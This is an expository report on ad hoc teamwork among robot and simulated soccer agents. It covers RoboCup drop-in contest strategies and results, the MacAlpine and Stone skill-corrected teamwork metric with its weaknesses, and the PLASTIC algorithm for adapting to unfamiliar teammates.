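After the 2014 and 2015 contests, the organisers asked every team for a paragraph on its strategy. In 2014, most robots went for the ball if it was close or if no other robot was going for it, and otherwise took a supporting position. Many teams used the same program as in their normal games.

To follow this rule, a robot has to know what its teammates are doing, and the messages were an unreliable guide. Most of their contents were only accurate if the sender knew its own position on the field, and many Naos did not. The Nao's camera has a narrow field of view and low resolution, and it became harder for the robots to locate themselves in 2015, when the league introduced white goals. Suppose a robot is three metres from the ball, and a teammate at the other end of the field wrongly reports that it is beside the ball. A robot that relies on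 this message will hold back, and nobody will play the ball. A robot that ignores all messages will go to the ball, though it will sometimes collide with a teammate.

Eight of the 17 teams that described their strategies in 2014 rejected at least some of the information they received from teammates. HTWK, HULKs and Berlin United discarded most of it, and Nao Devils and Philosopher discarded all of it. Some of the distrustful teams avoided conflicts by giving their robot a fixed position, either in its own half or near the centre, where it waited for the ball to come near and then kicked or dribbled it toward the opponents' goal. According to the RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2014 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2014), Berlin United tried to keep its robot out of the pile of robots around the ball.

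B-Human tested each teammate's messages before using them. Its robot compared where it saw the ball with where the teammate reported it. If the two matched several times within a certain period, the robot treated that teammate as reliable and took its position and intentions into account. The ball is a good choice for this test because there is only one, whereas the robots all look the same and are hard to identify from a distance. The test also detects the most common fault, which is a robot being wrong about its own position, because such a robot will usually report the ball in the wrong place too.

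Teams that were cautious about their teammates' messages did well in 2014. Of the top five, B-Human checked messages before using them, and three others discarded most or all of them. Only TJArk, in fourth place, used its teammates' information without filtering it. But the four cautious teams had other advantages. All of them had practised at a drop-in contest at the RoboCup German Open a few months earlier, and three had also taken part in 2013. B-Human, Nao Devils and TJArk had also built their programs on B-Human's public code. Genter and colleagues doubt that this helped, because the code has no special components for drop-in games and many teams that used it did much worse.

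By 2015, when the organisers had begun to check the messages, more teams were using them. Of the 19 teams that described how they handled messages, nine used them, three used them after a plausibility check, and seven ignored them. The top four teams all used messages, and B-Human and Nao Devils filtered out unreliable ones. RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2015 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2015) includes a more cooperative approach by Austrian Kangaroos, whose robot could choose its role by a weighted vote among its teammates' suggestions.

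The teams' strategies for playing the ball also differed in 2015. The eight teams that wrote special behaviour for playing with strangers generally did better than the seven that used their normal program with small changes. Three teams kept their robot back in defence, where it mostly did not defend well. Five had a robot that looked for the ball and kicked it toward the opponents' goal, ignoring the other players. One of these, NTU RoboPAL from Taiwan, came fifth out of 27 even though its robot also ignored all messages, so a player could finish near the top without trying to coordinate.

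HTWK, the 2015 winner, went back to ignoring teammates' messages in 2016 after its own tests showed that this worked better than trusting them. At least six other teams wrote that year that they disregarded or did not believe what teammates reported. Such distrust can reinforce itself. RoboEireann sent no useful information about its intentions because it expected many teammates to ignore it, and UT Austin Villa suggested no roles because it did not trust the information it received. Each decision was sensible for the team's own robot, but it gave teammates less reason to rely on that robot's messages.

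The judges also influenced the robots' behaviour. Some teams avoided playing in goal in 2014 because they thought a goalkeeper had fewer chances to earn judges' points. In the 2016 drop-in games, B-Human's robot passed the ball because passes earned points, although the team switched passing off in normal games. The robot also pointed at a teammate when passing or leaving the ball to it, and waved when waiting for a pass. B-Human explained that the audience and the judges could not otherwise know whether the robot had done something on purpose. The gestures made the robot's teamwork easier to reward, but B-Human did not describe any way for the robot's teammates to read them.

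### The all-star games

In 2014 and 2015, the five best drop-in robots formed a team and played the champion of the main tournament. The organisers hoped a team of strangers could one day match a standard team.

In the first of these games, rUNSWift beat a group of robots from five different teams 4–2. This was a respectable defeat for the group, since rUNSWift had scored 42 goals and conceded only one in its seven tournament games. Its closest tournament match was the final, a 5–1 win over HTWK.

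In 2015, the all-stars lost 5–0. Four of the five robots came from the same teams as the year before, and the fifth came from NTU RoboPAL instead of TJArk. This time, several robots kept going for the ball at the same time, and none stayed consistently in attack or defence. Genter and colleagues suggest that these teams had programmed their robots to be wary of teammates, and that the robots could not adapt when their teammates were good.

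This could happen because a robot that assumes no teammate will reach the ball is useful on a team where that is usually true, but five such robots get in each other's way. If so, playing well with weak strangers would be a separate skill from playing well with strong ones, and the drop-in ranking would mainly measure the first.

But the two results don't fit this explanation very well. HTWK, Nao Devils and Berlin United were more distrustful in 2014, when they discarded most or all messages, yet the all-stars did better that year. By 2015, all three were using messages. Some of the crowding could be due to a stronger opponent or to the arrival of NTU RoboPAL, whose robot chased the ball and ignored messages. In a fairer test, the same five robots would play many games, some with weak teammates and some with each other.

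### Drop-in games after 2015

The drop-in contest became voluntary again in 2016, and almost all teams in the Standard Platform League applied to take part. The RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Rule Book* (2016) still had an appendix for the contest, but the 2023 edition no longer did. The league ended after the 2025 competition, according to DFKI (2025), the German research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen.

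By then, drop-in games had moved to RoboCup's Humanoid League, in which teams could build their own robots. In *Robots as Individuals in the Humanoid League*, Paetzel, Baltes and Gerndt (2016) proposed the games mainly to save money. The league planned to require larger robots and more of them, and drop-in games would let a university that could afford only one still compete. They also wanted stricter rules for judging. For example, a pass would count as successful if the ball stopped within 30 centimetres of a teammate, and a robot would lose a point for touching a teammate for more than a second. Such rules leave less to the judge's opinion, although someone still has to watch every robot.

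The Humanoid League introduced drop-in games in 2017. NimbRo, the University of Bonn's team, won both the main tournament and the drop-in games among the medium-sized robots that year. *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (Rodriguez, Farazi and colleagues, 2018) reports that NimbRo finished the drop-in games with 21 points, 19 more than the next team. In 2018, if one side was short of players, the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Drop-In Teams* allowed the organisers to rest players on the other side until the numbers were equal.

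The best teams in this league often won both the main tournament and the drop-in contest. NimbRo did so again among the largest robots in 2022 and 2023, and in its four drop-in games in 2023 its robots scored 26 goals and conceded none. According to the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Schedule and Results RC-HL 2025* (2025), Boosted HTWK won both contests among the small robots in 2025, while CAU Mountain&Sea won the drop-in contest among the large ones and came second in the main tournament. These results are weak evidence about cooperation, because the robots differed in their bodies as well as their programs, and the largest ones played in such small teams that one superior robot could decide a game almost alone.

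There were exceptions, such as NUbots, which came fourth of 16 in a main tournament (apparently that of 2024) but 14th of 16 in the drop-in games. Cooperation among strangers was still poor ten years after the first contest. Hamburg Bit-Bots' *Conclusion of RoboCup 2023* (2023) describes a morning of drop-in games as chaotic and says that robots from different teams generally don't cooperate very well.

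The Humanoid League and the Standard Platform League merged in 2026 to form the Humanoid Soccer League, which does not appear to have continued the drop-in games. RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026) lists tournaments for small, medium and large robots and a research challenge, but no drop-in contest. RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Call for Participation* now gives universities with few robots other ways to take part, by encouraging joint teams and offering robots on loan. Like a drop-in team, a joint team mixes robots from different universities, but its members can agree on everything before the first match.

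## Separating teamwork from individual skill in simulated soccer

According to RoboCup's rules, the 2015 drop-in contest in the 3D simulation league was meant to develop players that "can be good teammates". But the score was still average goal difference, which a player can raise simply by walking faster. In the Standard Platform League, the organisers used human judges to correct for this. In a 2017 paper, MacAlpine and Stone instead proposed estimating how many goals a player's skill alone should be worth in drop-in games and subtracting this estimate from the actual result.

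### Three years of results in the 3D league

The rank correlation between drop-in and main tournament results was 0.58 in 2013. MacAlpine and Stone's conference slides give values of 0.79 for 2014 and 0.73 for 2015. Because of these correlations, they suspected that the drop-in score mostly measures individual skill. The values come from replays of the contests, since the events themselves had only four, five and eight games, respectively.

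In *UT Austin Villa*, MacAlpine, Depinet and colleagues (2014) replayed each of the 1,386 possible line-ups for 2014 once. The scores below are average goal differences, and most of the replay scores have standard errors of about 0.07.

| 2014 entrant | Place in main tournament | Drop-in score at the event | Drop-in score in the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Austin Villa | 1 | 1.75 | 1.782 |
| FCPortugal | 4 | 0.80 | 0.574 |
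| SEU Jolly | 5–8 | 1.20 | 0.430 |
| magmaOffenburg | 3 | −0.25 | 0.170 |
| RoboCanes | 2 | 1.20 | 0.129 |
| BahiaRT | 5–8 | −1.60 | −0.178 |
| HfutEngine | 5–8 | −0.75 | −0.383 |
| KarachiKoalas | 9–12 | 0.80 | −0.525 |
| L3M-SIM | 9–12 | −1.50 | −0.610 |
| FUT-K | 5–8 | −0.40 | −0.687 |
| Mithras3D | 9–12 | −1.75 | −0.703 |

There were ten entrants in 2015, so there were 126 possible line-ups. MacAlpine, Hanna and colleagues (2015) replayed each line-up ten times in *UT Austin Villa*.

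| 2015 entrant | Place in main tournament | Drop-in score at the event | Drop-in score in the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Austin Villa | 1 | 1.625 | 1.823 |
| FCPortugal | 3 | −0.125 | 0.340 |
| BahiaRT | 4 | −0.125 | 0.182 |
| magmaOffenburg | 6 | −0.125 | −0.039 |
| FUT-K | 2 | −0.625 | −0.052 |
| RoboCanes | 7 | −0.375 | −0.180 |
| CIT3D | 9 | 1.125 | −0.361 |
| HfutEngine3D | 10 | −0.125 | −0.501 |
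| Apollo3D | 5 | −0.875 | −0.593 |
| Nexus3D | 8 | −0.375 | −0.620 |

Results from the eight games of the 2015 event alone were almost unrelated to those of the main tournament, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (calculated here from the table). CIT3D came second at the event but seventh in the replays, and FUT-K came ninth at the event after finishing second in the main tournament.

UT Austin Villa's scores also suggest that skill matters a great deal. The team used the same drop-in strategy in all three years, yet its replay score rose from 0.784 in 2013 to 1.782 in 2014. The 2014 team paper attributes the good result partly to longer kicks and a new robot body type with toes. The other entrants changed too, so the comparison is not controlled, but a better way of cooperating cannot explain the rise if the strategy was the same.

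### An expected score from skill alone

MacAlpine and Stone estimate skill by having a team of copies of agent *a* play against a team of copies of agent *b*. They call the average goal difference relSkill(*a*, *b*). If *a*'s team wins by two goals on average, relSkill(*a*, *b*) is 2 and relSkill(*b*, *a*) is −2.

They then estimate the result of a mixed game between sides *A* and *B* by averaging these values over all pairs of opponents:

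$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A,\;b\in B}\text{relSkill}(a,b)$$

An agent's expected drop-in score is the average of these estimates over every possible line-up that includes it. Suppose there are *N* agents in the contest and *K* on each side. (In the 3D league, an entrant's two identical players count as one agent, so *K* is 5.) Most terms cancel out. For any two agents *c* and *d* other than *a*, there are as many line-ups with *c* on *a*'s side and *d* on the other as the reverse, and relSkill(*c*, *d*) is the negative of relSkill(*d*, *c*). Only the pairs that include *a* remain. Agent *a* faces any given rival in a fraction *K*/(*N* − 1) of its games, and in each of them that pair has a weight of 1/*K*². Multiplying the two gives

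$$\text{skillAGD}(a)=\frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{b\neq a}\text{relSkill}(a,b)$$

where AGD stands for average goal difference. In other words, skillAGD is the average winning margin of a whole side of copies, divided by the number of agents on a side. If five copies of an agent win by an average of five goals, one copy should be worth one goal to a mixed team.

The agent's actual average over all possible drop-in games is its dropinAGD. The teamwork score is the difference between the two:

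$$\text{teamworkAGD}(a)=\text{dropinAGD}(a)-\text{skillAGD}(a)$$

A positive value means that the agent's mixed teams did better than its results with copies of itself would predict.

### Players that barge in on strangers

Checking such a score requires agents whose skill and teamwork are known in advance. MacAlpine and Stone built five versions of their own player that differed only in maximum walking speed, from 100% down to 60%. They ran 100 games between each pair of versions, with each team made up entirely of copies of one version. The table gives the average goal difference for the agent in each row.

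| | Agent90 | Agent80 | Agent70 | Agent60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent100 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 1.73 |
| Agent90 | | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| Agent80 | | | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Agent70 | | | | 0.16 |

All five follow UT Austin Villa's usual rule of leaving the ball to a teammate who is closer. The researchers then made a second version with poor teamwork at each speed. This version goes to the ball even when a stranger on its own side is closer or already there, and gets in the way. Among copies of itself it behaves exactly like the normal version, so the two versions have the same skillAGD.

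The test pool therefore had ten agents, two at each speed. Agent100's skillAGD can be worked out from the first row of the table. Its barging twin is equally skilled and contributes 0, and each of the other four speeds counts twice:

$$\text{skillAGD}(\text{Agent100})=\frac{2\,(0.24+0.78+1.36+1.73)}{5\times 9}=\frac{8.22}{45}\approx 0.183$$

The ten agents played all 126 possible line-ups ten times, for a total of 1,260 games.

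| Walking speed | skillAGD | dropinAGD, normal | dropinAGD, barging | teamworkAGD, normal | teamworkAGD, barging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.021 | −0.074 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.123 | −0.018 | 0.013 | −0.128 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.087 | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| 70% | −0.118 | 0.017 | −0.169 | 0.135 | −0.051 |
| 60% | −0.174 | −0.055 | −0.196 | 0.119 | −0.022 |

Barging lowered an agent's goal difference by 0.15 goals per game on average. Ranking by dropinAGD alone would hide this, because the fastest barging agent ranks above three of the normal ones. With teamworkAGD, all five normal agents rank above all five barging ones. A random ordering would produce this split once in 252 times, though the lowest normal agent is only 0.035 goals above the highest barging one.

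The ranking failed when the researchers used a wider range of speeds. In a second test, with seven normal agents at 40% to 100% speed and three barging agents, the barging agent at 50% speed had a teamworkAGD of −0.004, higher than three of the normal agents. The slowest normal agent, Agent40, had by far the highest score, 0.440, although its teamwork was no better than that of the other normal agents.

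SkillAGD exaggerates how much a weak player harms a mixed team. A full team of Agent40s lost by an average of about 3.6 goals, which gives a skillAGD of −0.710, but Agent40's dropinAGD in mixed teams was only −0.270. This is probably because a faster teammate often reaches the ball first, so the slow player has less influence on the game. Between Agent40 and Agent100, skillAGD rises by 1.12 goals and dropinAGD by only 0.69. Subtracting skillAGD from dropinAGD therefore gives a score that falls as skill rises, even among agents with identical teamwork.

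### Correcting for skill a second time

MacAlpine and Stone corrected this with reference agents, which have the same teamwork but different speeds. The reference agents' teamworkAGD values should be equal, so they added an offset to each that brought it to zero. To find the offset for any other agent, they plotted the offsets of the *n* reference agents against skillAGD and fitted a polynomial of degree *n* − 1, which passes exactly through every point. An agent's normTeamworkAGD is its teamworkAGD plus its offset.

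The method subtracts skill in the first step and adds it back with the offset, so the final score is the agent's dropinAGD minus the dropinAGD that the curve implies for a reference agent of the same skill. A score of 0.2 means that, when playing with strangers, the agent does 0.2 goals per game better than an equally skilled reference agent would.

In the second test, the researchers used five normal agents as references and held out Agent50 and Agent90 to check the curve. The two held-out agents should have had normalised scores of zero, and they scored −0.024 and 0.020. The three barging agents scored between −0.125 and −0.196, so the correction again separated the two kinds of agent. This check was fairly easy, because the held-out agents ran the same program as the references and walked at speeds between theirs.

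### Predicting games that nobody has played

All these scores require a dropinAGD from every possible line-up, which soon becomes impractical. Ten agents with five on a side allow 126 line-ups, but fifteen agents allow 378,378. MacAlpine and Stone therefore play some of the games and predict the rest with a linear model:

$$\text{score}(A,B)=\sum_{a\in A}S_a-\sum_{b\in B}S_b+\sum_{\{a,a'\}\subset A}T_{aa'}-\sum_{\{b,b'\}\subset B}T_{bb'}+\sum_{a\in A,\,b\in B}O_{ab}$$

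*S* is an agent's individual strength, *T* is how well two agents play together, and *O* is how well one agent plays against another. Ten agents require 100 of these coefficients, and fifteen require 225. The researchers estimate them by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the squared prediction errors. Each pair must have played at least once as teammates and once as opponents. For ten agents, the greedy algorithm that schedules drop-in games can meet this requirement in five games, but so few games leave most of the coefficients undetermined.

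They tested the model on the two sets of 1,260 games by fitting it to half of the line-ups. Compared with averaging the results of those 630 games alone, adding the model's predictions reduced the mean squared error by 50% in the first set and 71% in the second. The typical error fell from about 0.025 to 0.018 goals in the first and from about 0.055 to 0.030 in the second. These errors are relative to the average of all 1,260 games, which includes the half used for fitting, so they understate how far the estimates are from the agents' true scores.

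These tests also can't show whether the model can identify agents that work especially well together. All ten agents played in every game, so each agent was either a teammate or an opponent of every other agent. The pair terms can then be rewritten as sums of individual strengths, so they add nothing to the predictions. The improvement came from adjusting for whom each agent happened to play with and against. The pair terms matter only when some agents sit out, as in the test with fifteen agents.

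### The 2015 entrants

MacAlpine and Stone applied the whole method to the released programs of the ten 2015 entrants. They added five reference agents with walking speeds from 100% to 30%, and ran 1,000 of the 378,378 possible drop-in games. To measure skill, they ran 100 games between each pair of agents, with each team made up of copies of one agent. The dropinAGD values below include the model's predictions.

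| 2015 entrant | skillAGD | dropinAGD | teamworkAGD | normTeamworkAGD | Rank by dropinAGD | Rank by normTeamworkAGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Austin Villa | 0.932 | 1.178 | 0.246 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| FCPortugal | 0.384 | 0.262 | −0.122 | 0.145 | 2 | 2 |
| FUT-K | 0.520 | 0.029 | −0.491 | −0.228 | 3 | 6 |
| BahiaRT | 0.328 | −0.029 | −0.357 | −0.097 | 4 | 4 |
| magmaOffenburg | 0.038 | −0.047 | −0.085 | 0.054 | 5 | 3 |
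| RoboCanes | 0.178 | −0.199 | −0.377 | −0.161 | 6 | 5 |
| HfutEngine3D | −1.124 | −0.470 | 0.654 | −0.446 | 7 | 8 |
| Apollo3D | −0.533 | −0.506 | 0.027 | −0.438 | 8 | 7 |
| CIT3D | −0.574 | −0.589 | −0.015 | −0.534 | 9 | 9 |
| Nexus3D | −0.676 | −0.763 | −0.087 | −0.740 | 10 | 10 |

Among these ten entrants, the rank correlation of skillAGD, as calculated here, is 0.88 with the drop-in score measured in the 1,000 games and 0.90 with the predicted scores in the table. Playing well with copies of oneself therefore predicted success with strangers even better than a place in the main tournament, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the replays. One reason may be that skillAGD comes from many more games than a tournament place does. It also comes from the same drop-in programs, whereas an entrant could use a different program in the main tournament.

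The normalised score changes the ranking only moderately. FUT-K falls from third to sixth, magmaOffenburg rises from fifth to third, and no other team moves more than one place. FUT-K's fall fits with its other results. In 2014, it shared fifth to eighth place in the main tournament but came tenth of eleven in the drop-in replays, and in 2015 it came second in the main tournament but fifth in the replays.

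MacAlpine and Stone also watched the players and saw that most of the agents with low teamwork scores got in their teammates' way when going to the ball. UT Austin Villa's player is programmed to avoid running into teammates, and it checks that it won't collide with anyone before taking a kickoff. These observations support the scores, though MacAlpine and Stone had themselves designed the formula, the reference agents and the player that ranked first.

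Without the second correction, HfutEngine3D would have ranked as the best teammate of the ten, even though a full team of its players lost by an average of 5.6 goals. Among the entrants, the rank correlation with skillAGD is −0.43 for the raw teamworkAGD and 0.81 for the normalised score, so the most skilled entrants tend to have the best normalised teamwork scores. Good programmers may well produce both skilled players and good teammates, but the correction could also be too strong.

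### A curve with no room for error

The reference agents' results suggest that it is too strong for the weaker entrants:

| Reference agent | skillAGD | dropinAGD |
|---|---|---|
| Agent100 | 1.095 | 1.031 |
| Agent80 | 0.772 | 0.577 |
| Agent65 | 0.355 | 0.091 |
| Agent50 | −0.278 | −0.129 |
| Agent30 | −1.456 | −0.437 |

The less skilled the reference agent, the worse it did with strangers. HfutEngine3D's skillAGD of −1.124 lies between those of Agent50 and Agent30, so an equally skilled reference agent should score between −0.129 and −0.437 with strangers. The curve gives −0.024, which is better than Agent50's score. The curve bulges in the wide gap between the two slowest reference agents. Apollo3D, CIT3D and Nexus3D fall in the same gap, so the method compares all four weak entrants with a reference player that does implausibly well.

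Connecting the five points with straight lines avoids the bulge. When the scores are recalculated this way for this report, HfutEngine3D rises from eighth to fifth, and the other nine entrants keep their relative order. The correlation with skillAGD falls from 0.81 to 0.61.

Bulges like this are common when a polynomial has to pass through every point, because the curve then fits the random errors as well as the pattern. Each agent played in about 667 of the 1,000 games, and the standard errors of the 2015 replays suggest that its plain average over that many games is uncertain by about 0.09 goals. If Agent65's score alone were wrong by that amount, the curve would shift by 0.30 goals at HfutEngine3D's level of skill. A straight line or a gentle curve that passes near the points would be less sensitive to such errors, and more reference agents at low speeds would help fill the gap.

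### Coordination that counts as skill

A better curve would not solve the more basic problem that a team of copies can also coordinate. MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge that team coordination may affect the results they use as a proxy for individual skill. For example, their own reference agents in the 2015 study tell teammates of exactly the same type where they are about to kick the ball, so that a teammate can run there early. This raises their skillAGD but does not help them when they play with strangers.

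The effect can be large. In the 2015 main tournament, UT Austin Villa used rehearsed set plays for kickoffs and corner kicks, such as a short pass to a teammate waiting to shoot. In their paper on that year's team, MacAlpine and colleagues played the full team against a version with the same individual skills but no set plays, and the full team won by an average of 1.52 goals. An advantage of this size against every opponent would raise an agent's skillAGD by 0.30 and lower its teamworkAGD by the same amount, which is twice the average loss from barging. The benefit varied by opponent, with set plays adding 0.6 goals against FUT-K, 0.2 against BahiaRT and none against FCPortugal.

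The test with barging agents could not reveal this problem, because those agents barged only into strangers. An agent that barges into everyone, including its own copies, would do worse in a team of copies. It would therefore get a lower skillAGD and a better teamwork score than an agent that spares its copies, even if the two behave identically in a drop-in game. An entrant that knew the formula could exploit this by making its players perform badly whenever they recognise each other. Conversely, a player that passes well to anyone gets little teamwork credit for it, because its passing also helps its copies and so counts as skill.

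So teamworkAGD is better understood as the gap between an agent's results with strangers and the results predicted from its play with copies of itself. It helps find exceptions such as FUT-K, but a low score can mean either that a player is a poor teammate or that its own team is unusually well coordinated. Another option is to compare an agent's score with the best score any partner could achieve with the same teammates, as a 2026 comparison of training methods does.

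### Measuring skill alone

Studies of people avoid the problem by testing each person's skill without teammates. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) first gave participants memory, reasoning and optimisation tasks to do alone. They then randomly assigned each person to several teams of three, which did similar tasks together, and predicted each team's result from its members' individual scores. Some people's teams consistently did better than predicted. A person one standard deviation higher on this measure of teamwork raised team performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. Such people scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but not on IQ once the researchers controlled for task skill.

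In *What Drives Team Success?*, Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using the online strategy game Age of Empires 2. The game has separate ratings for one-against-one and team games, and it assigns many players to temporary teams. After accounting for solo skill, the researchers also found that some players consistently improved their teams' results. This benefit was larger in teams whose members had played together before, so even in people, the ability to work well in a team may depend partly on familiarity.

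Another approach is to estimate the two abilities together instead of subtracting one from the other. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes how Riedl and Weidmann did this for people working with an AI system. Their model estimates solo and collaborative ability from the tasks people solve alone and with the AI. It fitted the data clearly better when it treated these abilities as separate.

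Robot soccer players could be tested in one-against-one games, and the 3D league already had two contests for individual skills. FUT-K came second in a running challenge in 2014 and third of six teams in a kicking accuracy challenge in 2015, which suggests that its poor drop-in results were not due to weak players. BahiaRT came last in the kicking challenge, missing the target by an average of 4.7 metres, but third in that year's drop-in replays. That is a surprisingly good result for a team that kicked so poorly, yet by the normalised score its teamwork was slightly below that of the reference agents. Kicking accuracy is only a small part of soccer skill, but it can be measured without teammates.

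## Agents that identify their teammates: the pursuit game and half-field soccer

Many drop-in soccer players used the same strategy with every teammate, apart from simple checks on whether to trust a teammate's messages. Barrett and colleagues built agents that adapt much more, using an algorithm called PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation). A PLASTIC agent stores information about past teammates, works out which of them its current teammates resemble, and chooses its actions to suit. In a pursuit game, a PLASTIC agent helped teams of student-written programs more than the teams' own players did, even though it had never played with those teams before.

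### The library and the choice of action

PLASTIC treats its teammates' behaviour as fixed and looks for the best response to it. Copying the teammates would be the simplest way to join an unfamiliar team, but a newcomer that copies bad players will also play badly.

One version of the algorithm, PLASTIC-Model, stores a model of each type of teammate. The model gives the probability of each action that type might take in a given situation. A programmer can write the models, or the agent can learn them from recordings of past teammates. During play, the agent simulates many futures from the current position. In each simulation, it predicts the teammates' moves with a model picked at random, favouring the more probable models. It then takes the action that worked best in the simulations.

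The other version, PLASTIC-Policy, stores a policy that the agent learned by playing with each past team. During play, the agent follows the policy for the past team that the current team most probably matches. To find that match, it searches its recordings of each past team for the moment most like the present one, then compares what happened next in the recording with what happens next in the current game. PLASTIC-Policy doesn't need to simulate future play, so it can handle soccer, where such simulation would be slow and inaccurate.

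However, each policy in PLASTIC-Policy's library is for playing with a whole team. In a drop-in game with robots from five different teams on a side, none of these policies would fit, even if the agent had played with all five teams before. Mirsky and colleagues therefore consider models of individual teammates more suitable for new combinations of players.

### Updating the belief after each move

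Both versions start by giving every type in the library the same probability, and they update these probabilities after each observed action. The standard method, Bayes' theorem, multiplies a type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken the observed action. If a model gives an action no chance at all, a single such action eliminates that type for good. This is too strict for imperfect models, so PLASTIC uses a gentler rule, the polynomial weights algorithm:

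$$\text{loss}=1-P(\text{action}\mid\text{type})$$

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{type})\propto(1-\eta\cdot\text{loss})\,P_{\text{old}}(\text{type})$$

The parameter η, which is at most 0.5, limits how much weight a type can lose after one action. With η = 0.5, the type can lose at most half its weight.

Suppose the library for the pursuit game has two types. A greedy predator heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey, and a considerate one often leaves that cell to a teammate. The agent watches a teammate make three moves, with η = 0.5:

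| Observed move | Chance under greedy model | Chance under considerate model | Belief in greedy (PLASTIC) | Belief in greedy (Bayes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Toward the nearest cell | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Toward the nearest cell | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0 |

After the first move, the greedy type has a loss of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45. The considerate type has a loss of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.75, gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.

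Under Bayes' theorem, the second move eliminates the greedy type, although that type fits the other two moves much better. Under PLASTIC's rule, the greedy type remains the most probable. PLASTIC-Model would use the greedy model in 62% of its simulations, while PLASTIC-Policy would follow its policy for greedy teammates. PLASTIC's rule also changes beliefs more slowly. With η = 0.1, the value used in the soccer experiments, the same three moves would raise the belief in the greedy type only to 0.52.

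If the library contains a teammate's true type, the rule converges to it when the teammate's moves are fully predictable, but not always when they are partly random. Barrett and colleagues write that it converges in every case. Suppose a teammate moves east 70% of the time and north 30% of the time, and η is 0.1. Over ten typical moves, the correct model keeps 0.97⁷ × 0.93³ ≈ 0.65 of its weight. A wrong model that always predicts east keeps 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so it gradually overtakes the correct one. This may do little harm, since the wrong model still predicts the most common move.

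### Pursuit with teammates written by students

Barrett and colleagues reused the pursuit game from their 2011 study, in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey. They counted the team's captures in 500 steps and averaged the count over 1,000 trials. PLASTIC-Model controlled one predator. For comparison, they replaced it with another copy of the teammates' own program, which restored the original team and did not adapt.

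They began with four simple programs of their own and told PLASTIC which one its teammates were using. The table shows some of the results:

| Grid | Teammates | Captures with teammates' own program | Captures with PLASTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Greedy | 67.77 | 91.68 |
| 5 × 5 | Aware of teammates | 63.88 | 80.45 |
| 20 × 20 | Greedy, partly random | 6.12 | 15.07 |
| 20 × 20 | New random destination each step | 2.60 | 14.47 |

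On the small grid, the researchers could calculate the exact best response. It reached 92.82 captures with greedy teammates and 81.04 with aware ones, and PLASTIC's planning by simulation came very close to both figures. When PLASTIC had to work out which of the four programs its teammates were using, it did only slightly worse than when it knew, and clearly better than the original teams.

The next test used 29 teams of predators written by students in a university class. The students were told to catch the prey as quickly as possible, and their instructions did not mention ad hoc teamwork. PLASTIC still had only the four simple models, none of which described a student's program. On the large grid, teams that PLASTIC joined as a stranger caught the prey 13.36 times per 500 steps, about a third more than the original teams' 9.97.

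Barrett and colleagues also measured how well the agent could predict its teammates' moves before meeting them, on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 1 is perfect knowledge. The four simple models scored 0.098 for the students' predators. Models learned from 50,000 steps of each student team scored 0.301, and leaving out the current team lowered this only to 0.280. The agent could predict an unfamiliar student's predators almost as well as familiar ones, so the students' programs must have had a lot in common.

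The captures followed the same pattern. PLASTIC did best when it had its teammates' actual program, and a little worse with a learned model of that program. Its performance dropped a little further when it had to identify the right model among all 29, and further still when the library held only models of the other 28 teams. Even then, it outperformed the original teams. All these differences were statistically significant.

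The students had taken the same class, which may explain why their programs were alike. Barrett and colleagues therefore tested the 29 learned models with 12 teams from the previous year's class, and PLASTIC again did much better than the original teams. In another test, the agent also watched its new teammates for 100 steps before joining them. It combined this short recording with the older ones to build an additional model, which improved its results further.

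In these tests, belonging to the original team was no advantage. A newcomer can more easily match the original members when the teammates are agents written as coursework than when they are a well-rehearsed soccer team, whose members may rely on conventions the newcomer doesn't know. PLASTIC was also probably a more skilled predator than most of its teammates, because it knew the rules exactly and could simulate the consequences of its moves. Measuring how much adaptation contributed would require comparing PLASTIC with an agent that plans equally well but always uses the same model of its teammates.

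### Half-field soccer with RoboCup teams

The soccer experiments include a comparison of this kind. They use half-field offense, a short version of 2D simulated soccer in which attackers try to score in one half of the field. The attackers fail if the defenders capture the ball, the ball leaves that half, or 50 seconds pass without a goal. Barrett and colleagues tested two attackers against two defenders and four attackers against five, counting the goalkeeper as a defender.

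PLASTIC-Policy controlled one attacker. The other attackers came from one of seven teams, made up of the public program agent2d and six leading teams from the 2013 RoboCup competition. Two of the six, Yushan and Axiom, had also entered the drop-in challenge. The agent first played 100,000 practice episodes with each team and learned a separate policy for each. It then joined one of the seven at random for a series of episodes, without knowing which one.

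The researchers compared PLASTIC with several other agents that could perform the same basic actions, such as passing, dribbling and shooting. One knew which team it had joined and used the right policy from the start. Another did not adapt to its team and used a single policy learned from all seven teams' data. A third chose among the seven policies by trial and error, based on how often each one led to a goal.

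With two attackers, the single policy scored in 38.2% of episodes. The trial-and-error agent needed about 1,750 episodes to match that and levelled off at 41.8% after about 10,000. PLASTIC did significantly better than both throughout the first 25 episodes and soon matched the agent that knew its team. PLASTIC learned faster because it could update its beliefs after every action, while the trial-and-error agent learned only whether each episode ended in a goal.

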